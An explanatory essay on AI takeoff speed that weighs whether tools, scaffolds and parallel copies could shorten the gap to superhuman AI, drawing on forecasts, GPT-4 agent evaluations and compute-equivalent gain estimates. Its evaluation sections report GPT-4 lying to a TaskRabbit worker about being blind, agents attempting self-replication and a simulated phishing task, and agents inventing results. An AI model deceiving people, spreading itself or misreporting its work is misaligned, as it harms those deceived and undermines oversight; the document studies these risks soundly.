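# Whether tools and copies of itself could shorten the gap between human-level and superhuman AI

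## The argument that tools and copies shorten the gap

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. Human-level AI does most cognitive work about as well as a competent human professional. Superhuman AI clearly outperforms the best humans at most cognitive work, or at a narrower field such as chess if one is specified. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes many years. The length matters because governments, companies and researchers would have about that long to see what was happening and respond.

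The straightforward way to get from human-level to superhuman AI is to train a stronger model with more computing power and better algorithms. Some forecasters think tools and copies could get there sooner. Once a model is about as capable as a person, its developer can connect it to tools and run many copies of it. The combined system might then outperform the best humans before anyone has trained a successor.

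### Where the gap begins and ends

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of that chapter, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. An eight-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom but fast by the definition above, and some disagreements about takeoff speed are only about labels.

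Neither human-level nor superhuman AI has a sharp threshold, because machines don't pick up skills in the order people do. Pocket calculators passed everyone at arithmetic decades ago, while early language models could recall more facts than any person but lost track of long tasks. If "human-level" means matching people at everything, a machine qualifies only once its weakest skill catches up. By then its other skills are far ahead, so the gap almost disappears by definition. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* concludes that a machine that reached human quality of thought would be superhuman at once, because it would already have a machine's other advantages. Defining "human-level" by most cognitive work instead of all of it prevents one weak skill from delaying the date, but it also makes the date a matter of judgement.

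"Superhuman" also has more than one possible meaning. Outperforming everyone together is a much higher standard than outperforming the best individual. Bostrom's curve passes the point where a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation before it reaches what he calls strong superintelligence.

A system can also be better than people in more than one way. Pablo's wiki entry *Speed superintelligence* defines the term as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Collective superintelligence* uses the definition from Bostrom's book, a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system.

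Extra copies most directly supply the collective form of superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that corporations are the nearest thing to it that already exists, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Large organisations get through far more work than any one employee could, but they do not reliably have better ideas than their best employee.

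Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and one of the main advocates of a very short takeoff, ranked adding more minds below making them bigger, faster or better in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013): "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". He argued that ten people working for ten years achieve things that a hundred people working for one year cannot, and that no number of chimpanzees will do a human's intellectual work. A fast processor can imitate several slow ones, but the reverse is not always true. He also cited Garry Kasparov's win in a chess match against "the World", a crowd of players choosing moves together. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy of copied human minds and found that copying alone could cut the doubling time of world output from about fifteen years to a year or a month. The argument that copies shorten the gap therefore owes more to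 Hanson than to Yudkowsky. Although Yudkowsky is the person best known for expecting a short gap, anyone who expects copies to account for most of the shortening disagrees with him.

### Four premises

Tool use means that a model calls outside software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a proof checker. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent is a model that runs inside a scaffold and takes many steps towards a goal without a human prompting each one. Self-delegation means that a model hands parts of a task to other instances of itself. An overhang is capability that an existing model does not yet show but could show if it had better tools or were used better.

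With those terms the argument comes apart into four premises:

1. Developers can add tools and scaffolds in days, while a new model takes months to train.
2. Tools and scaffolds repair specific weaknesses, such as poor memory and unreliable arithmetic.
3. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that can train one can at once run many copies.
4. Copies that work on AI research bring the next model sooner.

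Someone can accept any of these and reject the rest.

Events at the end of 2025 offer some evidence that scaffolds can bring quick gains, but the evidence is ambiguous. In October the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that the models were "not there" and that autocomplete was still the best use of them for programming. By late December he felt he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the agents, memory, tools and other parts that had appeared over the previous year. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* (2025) took this as a sign that the best programmers were now chasing improvements already within their reach, as one would expect in an overhang. But Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, only a month before Karpathy changed his mind. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, credits that model together with Claude Code, the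 scaffold Anthropic built for it. Testimony like this can't establish how much each contributed.

"Days" may also be too short. A developer can add a tool in an afternoon, but making a model use it well may take another round of training. For example, researchers published the technique of prompting a model to reason step by step in 2022, but OpenAI's o1, a model trained to do so systematically, didn't come out until 2024.

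In a talk that *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* (2022) summarises, the physicist Jared Kaplan pointed out that when a model writes a program in one pass with a constant rate of error, the chance that the program works falls exponentially with its length. If each line is right 99% of the time and one wrong line is fatal, a 100-line program works about 37% of the time and a 500-line program less than 1%. Kaplan suggested doing what human programmers do, which is to write bad code until it works. This requires a tool that runs the code and reports failures, such as an interpreter. The model then no longer needs to get every line right the first time, only to recognise and fix its mistakes. A small addition can therefore have a large effect when it repairs a weakness that was limiting the model's other abilities.

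Better tools would not fix every weakness. A programmer commenting on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* described asking Claude Code to restore a user's session after a lost connection. The agent could not find a working design, and when given a correct plan, it left out the crucial step. Automatic tests caught the omission, but the agent responded with a different fix that was not in the plan, until the programmer told it to read the plan again. The tests could not supply the judgement needed to correct the error. This was in December 2025, and stronger models have followed, but the distinction between lacking a tool and lacking judgement applies to them too.

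The standard calculation for copies is Holden Karnofsky's, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes. It assumes a human-level system that takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The training operations would therefore cover 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computer that trained the system could run some 300 million copies for a year, which is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is more cautious in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the resources that trained a powerful model to run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world and other software may slow them down.

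These numbers depend on running costs staying low, but developers have been deliberately raising those costs because many recent models do better when they use more computation per answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, notes that this reduces the number of copies a developer can run at once and makes the first human-level systems more expensive. If reaching human level took a hundred times more computation per answer, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million. That would still be an enormous workforce, but long-running agents and large numbers of copies use the same machines, so a forecast cannot count the full benefit of both.

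### The coding assistant that helps to build itself

The premise about research draws on the oldest idea of the four, and *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* illustrates it with a simple example. Copilot is a coding assistant that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. If it completes 1% of lines correctly, programmers work about 1% faster, including those building the next Copilot. The next version then arrives a little sooner and completes about 2%, and so on. The team and its tool improve together, so the AI never has to rewrite itself unaided. The post predicts that such a system would cross the gap in months or years. A small team that uses its own coding assistant to build the next one needs little from outside, so it could also do this in private.

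The post listed reasons why the loop might stall. One was Kaplan's problem with long programs. Another was limited data. GitHub, the main public store of code, held about 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of Python after duplicates were removed, while GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. Readers added more reasons, and one cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a machine does a share *p* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Automating 90% of AI research at infinite speed would therefore make research only ten times faster, because people would still do the other tenth at the old pace.

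Coding assistants kept improving in the years that followed. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, merged 259 sets of changes in thirty days of late 2025, adding 40,000 lines and removing 38,000. It also reports that Claude Code running Opus 4.5 wrote every line, including all of Cherny's contributions to Claude Code itself. Cherny has an interest in promoting the product, and many of the changes may have been small. Even so, a tool that writes its own next version is very close to the scenario in the 2022 post.

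But the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. By the post's arithmetic, 1% of lines means 1% more productivity, so an assistant that writes 100% of lines should leave the programmer with nothing to do. Cherny still had work to do, because people still had to decide what to build, check it and steer the agent. The post had acknowledged that the assistant would take the easiest lines first. A commenter on the 2025 post added that a better coding agent does not by itself improve the underlying model. The time saved on code must also lead to better training runs, which is why laboratories have since tried to measure the speed of their research directly.

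### One push or a process that feeds itself

Tools, repairs and copies each give a one-time jump in performance that does not cause further jumps. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every six months and a new scaffold multiplies it by four. Every level of ability then arrives a year early. If developers put the scaffold on every model as they go, that includes human-level AI, so the gap between human-level and superhuman AI does not change. A jump shortens the gap only if it comes after AI reaches human level and before it becomes superhuman, so there must still be an overhang of unused gains when AI reaches human level.

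A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought this unlikely. Developers will use every source of improvement they can find along the way, so the easy ones should already be in use by the time AI reaches human level. This is a good objection for most tools, since companies sell access to their models and have every reason to add tools early. It is weaker for copies. A thousand copies that often botch their part of a task may take more work to check than they save, but a fairly small improvement in reliability could make them worth using. In that case the jump would come near human level, because copies would not have been reliable enough to help before then.

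Research by copies is different because its results are used to improve the copies themselves. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the holder of a bond worth 1 sets the interest aside as cash, the total interest grows linearly, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the rate of return and *t* is time. If the holder reinvests it, growth depends on the amount already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as optimization power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Past a point Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself.

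A loop in which AI helps build its successors speeds up progress only if each model increases research speed by a larger factor than the work needed for the next one grows. For example, if the first model takes 12 months to build, each new model doubles research speed, and each successor needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the waits are 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each successor needs 2.5 times as much work, the waits are 12, 15 and 18.75 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping to build AI. A reader of the 2022 post made the same point about Copilot, saying that a 1% gain in speed does not accelerate progress unless the next version takes less than 1% more work to develop.

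The historical evidence is mixed. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting, discusses a period in which the computing power that a dollar buys rose a millionfold (about twenty doublings), while the labour needed to keep improving it rose 18-fold (about four doublings). He argues that if the extra computing power could run AI scientists and engineers, the supply of researchers would grow far faster than the need for them. This assumes that AI workers can replace human ones throughout, and that progress is limited by labour rather than by factories or experiments. In a less encouraging example from *Superintelligence 6*, public funding for renewable energy in rich countries jumped around 1980, with little visible effect on measures of progress in those technologies.

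A one-time jump can still affect the loop. *Hard Takeoff* compares a slowly self-improving AI to a pile of uranium. Adding uranium doesn't change how an atom splits, but past a certain size, each split causes more than one other and the reaction keeps growing. Millions of copies might start a similar process in AI research if they sped it up past the point where improvements outpace the rising difficulty. The strongest case for a short gap therefore combines the premises about copies and research, and each premise needs different evidence.

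| Premise | Effect on the gap | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools come faster than models | One-time jump | An unchanged model gains a lot from a new scaffold within weeks | The gains appear only after developers train a model to use the tools |
| Tools repair weaknesses | One-time jump | Notes, tests or a calculator remove the failures that ended long tasks | The same tasks still fail, through bad plans or bad judgement |
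| Many copies can run at once | One-time jump | Running costs stay low, and more copies keep solving harder problems | Human-level work needs so much computation that few copies fit, or results level off after a handful |
| Copies speed up the next model | Compounding | Equal improvements take less and less time with staff and hardware held constant | AI does more of the research and the pace stays the same |

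In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, written well before 2018, Yudkowsky proposed a sharper test for the last row. He asked how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers had to design it on computers from 1998, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had sealed computers from 2018. He did not know the answers because he had not worked at Intel. An AI laboratory could run the first half of the experiment by taking coding agents away from some of its teams.

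### Why Yudkowsky expected a short last step

Compounding is Yudkowsky's main reason, but *Hard Takeoff* gives several others that would hold without it. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet only humans build computers, which suggests that a few final changes to a mind can make an outsized difference. Yudkowsky considers this only a light hint, since evolution had millions of years to make many changes. An AI might also spread onto five thousand times as many machines in five minutes, by renting them or breaking into them, whereas hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made improvement only ten times faster, that would still be a large gain. Processors run at billions of cycles a second, while neurons fire around a hundred times a second, so the first good thinking software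 might run very fast from the start. Finally, Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the textbook.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds an argument from the fossil record. If extra intelligence had brought sharply falling returns, better brain design should have let our ancestors get by with smaller brains that used less energy. Instead, their brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so each improvement in design must have made additional brain tissue more worth having. There is also no known reason why building minds should suddenly become harder just past the human level. (One reason proposed later is that language models learn from human writing and so level off near human ability.) Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system should either stall or improve very rapidly, with steady progress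 only in a narrow range of conditions between the two.

Critics disputed the narrow band. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* observed that *m* in the equation can take any value, so the mathematics does not separate fast takeoffs from slow ones. Another asked how someone who disclaimed quantitative prediction could rule out a takeoff of six months or more. Coding assistants later became useful to AI developers well before anyone called them human-level, and their usefulness grew gradually. A commenter on the 2022 post counted this as direct evidence against a critical threshold, and it does weigh against the idea that an AI contributes nothing until its last part is in place. Someone replied in the same thread that the threshold may still be ahead. That remains possible, but anyone who relies on that possibility now needs to say where the threshold is.

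## GPT-4 with a command loop and copies of itself, 2023

The first public test of tools and self-delegation together took place in early 2023, shortly before GPT-4's release. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI risk. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR, a separate organisation. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the release, ARC ran the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, given a rented server, a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

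ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested "ineffective" at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own, though it could not train them further for the task and never had the final version, which could handle longer prompts. Individual steps sometimes went well. In one exchange, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Another of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to a literature search and some chemistry software, and the combination found a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. So tools could already make up for something the model lacked, at least when the job was short and a person had picked the tools.

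### One turn of the loop

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe how METR's agents worked. Each turn has four steps:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that contains the goal and a list of possible actions.
2. The model writes out some reasoning if it needs to, and then the action it wants to take.
3. The scaffold finds the action in the text and carries it out, for example by running a command on a virtual machine. A human overseer often checks actions with side effects first.
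4. The scaffold adds the reasoning, the action and the result to the end of the prompt, and the next turn begins.

If the goal is to summarise a file, the model might use its first turn to print the file and its second to return a summary. The model doesn't change between turns, so the growing prompt serves as its memory of the task. The release version of GPT-4 in these tests could take only about 32,000 tokens, and when the prompt exceeded that limit, the simplest scaffold dropped the earliest actions.

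The model could also delegate a subtask by describing it, and the scaffold would then start a new instance. The new instance had an empty history, so its parent had to send it everything it needed in a message. Only one instance ran at a time, so the copies saved space in the prompt but no time. These tests therefore provide no evidence about what thousands of copies could do in parallel.

### AutoGPT

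The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4. AutoGPT had GPT-4 break a goal into tasks, order them and carry them out, using plug-ins to browse the web and an external memory to keep track of its work. At about the same time, a venture capitalist released BabyAGI, a similar program with code written by GPT-4. AutoGPT soon reached the top of GitHub's rankings.

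That spring, Zvi wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program had accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he conceded that some people found it useful for market research. It got distracted, got stuck in loops and left work half-finished. Zvi expected it to improve quickly. He thought the loops looked easy to fix and that the version two weeks later would be much better, even with the same underlying model.

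But by the end of 2023 most people had given up on both programs, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). GPT-4 could usually write a reasonable list of tasks and sometimes finish a few of them, but then it would make a small mistake, fail to correct it and become more and more confused. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing its first task instead of starting the second.

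Understanding AI explains this with an experiment that the computer scientist Stephane Ross began around 2009. Ross trained a neural network to play a racing game by imitating his own driving. Because Ross drove well and rarely left the middle of the road, the network saw few examples of how to return to it. Once the network drifted, it was in an unfamiliar situation, so it made a worse mistake and eventually drove off the track. A language model that has mostly learned to imitate text has a similar problem on long tasks. Each mistake makes the next more likely, which is worse than the constant error rate in Kaplan's calculation. Kaplan's remedy was to let the model fix its own mistakes, which GPT-4 often could not do.

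A benchmark from that November shows how little the loop added. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on a government website. People answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plug-ins 15%. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists the scores of several systems built on GPT-4:

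| System | All questions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.0% | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 5.0% | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plug-ins | 14.6% | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| FRIDAY, a 2024 scaffold, with GPT-4 | 24.3% | 40.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |

The hidden test set has 300 questions, so AutoGPT got about three more right than GPT-4 did alone, and it did slightly worse on the middle level. Plug-ins more than tripled the score, but a person chose them for each question, so some of the gain came from human judgement. The FRIDAY result is better evidence for an overhang, because it suggests that GPT-4 had a good deal of ability that AutoGPT had failed to bring out. However, FRIDAY may have used a newer version of the model, and GPT-4 Turbo, an update from late 2023, scored 6.7% alone. Even with the better scaffold,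 GPT-4 got only about a quarter of the questions right, on a test that people find easy.

### Four agents and twelve tasks

METR released its own study in August 2023 and published it as a paper in December. *ARC Evals new report* presented the study as a pilot for the kind of testing that larger models would need. Kinniment and colleagues ran four agents once on each of the same 12 tasks. Two agents used the release version of GPT-4. One could only reason and run commands, while the other could also search and browse the web, run Python, summarise files and delegate. The third used this fuller scaffold with a pre-release GPT-4, and the fourth used a similar scaffold with Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Human overseers overrode refusals and simulated some risky actions, but they generally did not help with the tasks.

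All four agents found a password in a set of files. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read stories. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included counting the dogs in a picture, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open-source language model on a rented server and carrying out a simulated phishing attack. The agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed it in 3.

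The paper's results are for numbered agents, but its descriptions of individual runs make it fairly clear which is which:

| Agent | Browser and delegation | Completed | Partly completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, release version | No | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4, release version | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4, pre-release version | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 1.3 | Yes | 2 | 0 |

With the same model, the fuller scaffold doubled the number of completed tasks. Both extra tasks involved reading web pages, so the browser probably accounts for them. METR had developed its browsing tool partly on the BBC task. There is no sign that the copies helped. On the task of installing a language model, the simpler agent got partway, while the fuller one failed because it delegated badly. Changing the model made at least as much difference as changing the scaffold. With the fuller scaffold, the release version completed four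 tasks and the pre-release version completed one, though the release version could also take longer prompts. Each task was run only once, so differences of this size could be luck.

The copies failed mostly because they lacked information. Agents often left out login details when they handed over a subtask, apparently overlooking that the new instance couldn't see them. In one run, the parent asked a copy to research someone without mentioning the person's university, and the copy researched somebody else with the same name. Agents also failed in ways familiar to AutoGPT's users. One got stuck in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't complete, and several invented results.

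Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to survive and spread on their own. They would not extend that conclusion to the next generation of models, by which they meant models with about 100 times more effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it). They also thought scaffolds might improve rapidly, because little research had gone into them so far.

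### Months away, or an overhang to use up

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, thought that changing how people run an existing model might be enough to make it better at AI research than Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, written in or after May 2023, calls this point the "Ilya threshold" and says a bigger model or a better algorithm could also reach it. It calls changes to how a model is run "runtime improvements". AutoGPT was one example, and in PauseAI's view it had shown that putting a model in a new setting unlocks radically new capabilities. PauseAI thought another such change might bring significant progress within minutes. It concluded that superintelligence could be months away, and that even a 1% risk of this was too high.

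The weak point in this argument is AutoGPT. Its design was new, but on the evidence above it could do very little that GPT-4 could not. PauseAI had a better example in GPT-4's success at writing code that obtained diamond equipment in Minecraft. GPT-4 did this with a scaffold called Voyager, which gave it a text description of the game and let it act through code. Researchers who removed parts of Voyager found that the parts mattered. But Minecraft is a contained world where the program soon gets feedback on whether an action worked, so success there is weak evidence about open-ended research.

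Others agreed that an overhang existed but drew the opposite practical conclusion. Zvi argued that people were certain to turn language models into agents, so it was better for them to start with weak models. Society would then have some warning as agents gradually became more capable, instead of suddenly facing very capable ones.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and co-wrote METR's study, put rough numbers on a similar argument in mid-2023. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small later investment could cause a large jump. Early work on agents would make the easy improvements before that happened. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would delay later progress by half a day, and was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. On the central guess,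 a ten-day speedup now would bring a distant milestone five days closer but make the period leading up to it five days longer. Christiano thought the later days were worth more, because people would understand the risks better by then. This left the net effect uncertain, and Christiano advised against speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. Christiano made the argument mainly to defend publishing test results such as METR's, even if they helped people build better agents.

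One reader objected that practice with weak agents would also teach people to build strong ones. Christiano had considered this kind of momentum and thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed about where capable agents would come from, and thought the fastest route was to train models from end to end on complicated tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding through trial and error. Scaffolds would then be a minor part of the system. Habryka had looked for a task that wasn't contrived where splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt, and had found none, but accepted Voyager as a good example when someone suggested it. Habryka was mainly disputing Christiano's claim that agents made of readable steps would be safer, but the argument also matters for the overhang, because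 if most of the available gains were in training, people who tinkered with scaffolds in 2023 were using up very little of them.

Christiano replied that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap answers, its step-by-step reasoning and its use of tools would keep widening.

### How the predictions turned out

Agents began to complete long tasks consistently in the second half of 2024, and Understanding AI links this to the industry's shift towards reinforcement learning. In early 2024, for example, the software company StackBlitz tried to build a product that would write a whole application from one request, but the models' code was not accurate enough. After new models arrived in the middle of the year, the company turned the same idea for a scaffold into Bolt.new.

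Habryka was therefore closer to the truth about training. But much of the improvement from training was in step-by-step reasoning and tool use, which Christiano had expected to matter more and more. Their dispute over the overhang is harder to settle, because nobody can know how 2023 would have gone without AutoGPT. The early scaffolds improved performance so little that they probably didn't use up much of the overhang.

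No superintelligence arrived in the months after PauseAI's warning. That doesn't refute a claim about a 1% risk, but PauseAI's proposed mechanism was tested fairly, since a great many people tried to improve GPT-4's scaffolds and none got anywhere near the Ilya threshold. In a 2024 version of the page, PauseAI listed "better runtimes" last of six factors and wrote of a "small chance" that superintelligence was months away. Zvi was right that agents would improve a great deal within two years, but wrong to expect that much improvement from scaffolds alone within two weeks.

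The 2023 scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. By October 2025 the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions, which are a different set from the hidden ones. The timing is still informative. Richards took sixteen days to put a loop around GPT-4, but developers took more than a year to train models that could work in one reliably. This supports the premise that people can build scaffolds much faster than models, but not the assumption that the benefits arrive just as fast. A new tool might help much sooner if the model, unlike GPT-4, has already learned to work in a loop.

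## Measuring a tool's value in training compute

A better scaffold may have lifted GPT-4 from 4% to 24% on GAIA, but the scores alone don't show how that compares with the benefit of a new model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on a common scale by asking how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Their survey covers anything that improves a model after pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text.

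In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson said that such improvements matter for takeoff because they could speed up more than other kinds of progress if AI systems suddenly supplied a great deal of research labour. Researchers can invent many of them without large experiments, and even those that need fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on a finished model) often take less than 1% of the original training compute.

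### From a test score to a multiple of compute

Suppose that a model trained with compute *C* gets a certain score on a test, and that an enhancement raises the score to *q*. Let *C′* be the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score *q*. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

CEG = *C′* / *C* = *f*⁻¹(*q*) / *C*

where *f* is the scaling curve, which gives the score of an unenhanced model for each amount of training compute. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for the score as five times the training compute.

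Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the published results they used rarely showed the whole curve, so they could often work out only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer is a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10^22, so the gain on those questions was a factor of more than 20.

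In other cases they estimated a point on the curve. OpenAI had trained a verifier, a model that rates proposed solutions to maths problems, by rewarding it for predicting whether the final answer was right. It then tried having people mark every step of the reasoning, and the score rose by about 8 percentage points. Under the old method, about 200 times as much pre-training compute had raised the score from 52% to 72%. If each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points, then

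CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Each point is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 1.3, so eight points are equivalent to multiplying it by about 8. The estimate depends on a straight line drawn through only two results.

### Five types of enhancement and their costs

Davidson and colleagues divide enhancements into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution selection (producing several answers and choosing one) and data generation (making better material for fine-tuning). The table gives some of their estimates. It shows the one-time compute each enhancement requires as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to run the enhanced model as a multiple of what the model needed before.

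| Type | Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer's five tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Tool use | A web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on open-ended questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Tool use | A store of text to look things up in | Up to 43 at predicting the next word | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Prompting | A few solved examples | About 2 to over 26 | None | 5 to 50 |
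| Prompting | A request to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programs | None | 80 |
| Solution selection | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 |
| Solution selection | A verifier trained on marked steps | 8 on harder maths | 0.001% | 1 |
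| Data generation | Carefully cleaned science and maths papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | 1 |
| Data generation | A larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Data generation | The model's own programs, checked by running them | Over 22 on coding | 0.04% | 1 |

Most of the gains in the survey are above 5, and many are above 20. Epoch AI, the research group where one of the paper's authors worked, published a summary with the same title, which puts the gain at 5 to 20 times in one place and typically 5 to 30 in another. The one-time costs are usually below 1% of the training cost. GPT-4's training compute cost roughly $50 million, so fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost about $50,000. Thousands of companies and university groups could afford this, but very few could afford to train GPT-4.

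A verifier can reduce the compute needed to train a system but increase the compute needed to run it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to run many copies. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat one with 175 billion that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. But the smaller model had to write 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier had to rate them all. Together this took 200 times as much compute as having the smaller model write one solution. The larger model takes only about 26 times as much, so the smaller system used nearly eight times as much compute per problem as the larger model. That may be worthwhile for a few hard problems, but not for running millions of copies.

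Tools add less compute at run time than scaffolds and verifiers, which get better answers mainly by running the model many more times. A calculator does arithmetic with almost no compute, and Toolformer and WebGPT take about as much compute to run as the same models without tools, at least by an estimate that counts only the model's own computation.

### What the multiples leave out

An enhancement can help a lot with one task and not at all with another. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation even though it had access to a translator. The store of text that gave a gain of 43 on Wikipedia articles made almost no difference on two other tests. More training compute usually improves a model on a wide range of tasks, so a tool that gives a gain of 20 on one task is much less useful overall than 20 times the compute.

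The scaling curve can also distort the result. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with PaLM, a Google model whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. Extra compute therefore improved PaLM less than it should have, which inflated the estimated gain. When they repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, the gain fell from more than 9 on many tests to between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests out of eight. On the eighth, the estimate was 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute, even though step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. The calculation failed because, without the step-by-step prompt, the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one, so the curve sloped downward.

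Many agents have no curve, because a bare language model can't browse the web, play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment, however much compute goes into training it. LATS has an estimate because its developers tested it on writing short programs, which a model can also do without tools. The measure therefore works worst for agents that can do something new once they have tools, and these are the agents that matter most to the argument about takeoff.

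It is also unclear how to combine gains. Multiplying Toolformer's factor of 20 by 9 for step-by-step reasoning and 26 for a verifier would give almost 4,700, which seems implausibly high. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but found few experiments on combinations. One tested AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its developers added six improvements in turn, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. However, three of the six lowered the score when added.

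Most of these results come from models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Larger models often gained more from an enhancement, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools at all, so the old figures might be too low for current models. They might equally be too high, because current models already have many of the enhancements built in.

An experiment with GPT-4 supports the second possibility. METR (2024) gave several versions of the model the same 195 fairly easy agent tasks. In the simplest scaffold, the raw pre-trained model succeeded 5% of the time, and OpenAI's June 2023 fine-tuned version succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had a second model choose the best of eight actions at every step. The success rate reached 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. OpenAI's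 fine-tuning had helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for the raw model, so the 5% may be unfairly low. It also expected better methods to bring substantial improvement. Still, GPT-4 gained far more from its developer's fine-tuning than from METR's considerable work on scaffolds, which is some evidence against a large overhang in a model that its developer has already trained well.

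### SaferAI's forecast

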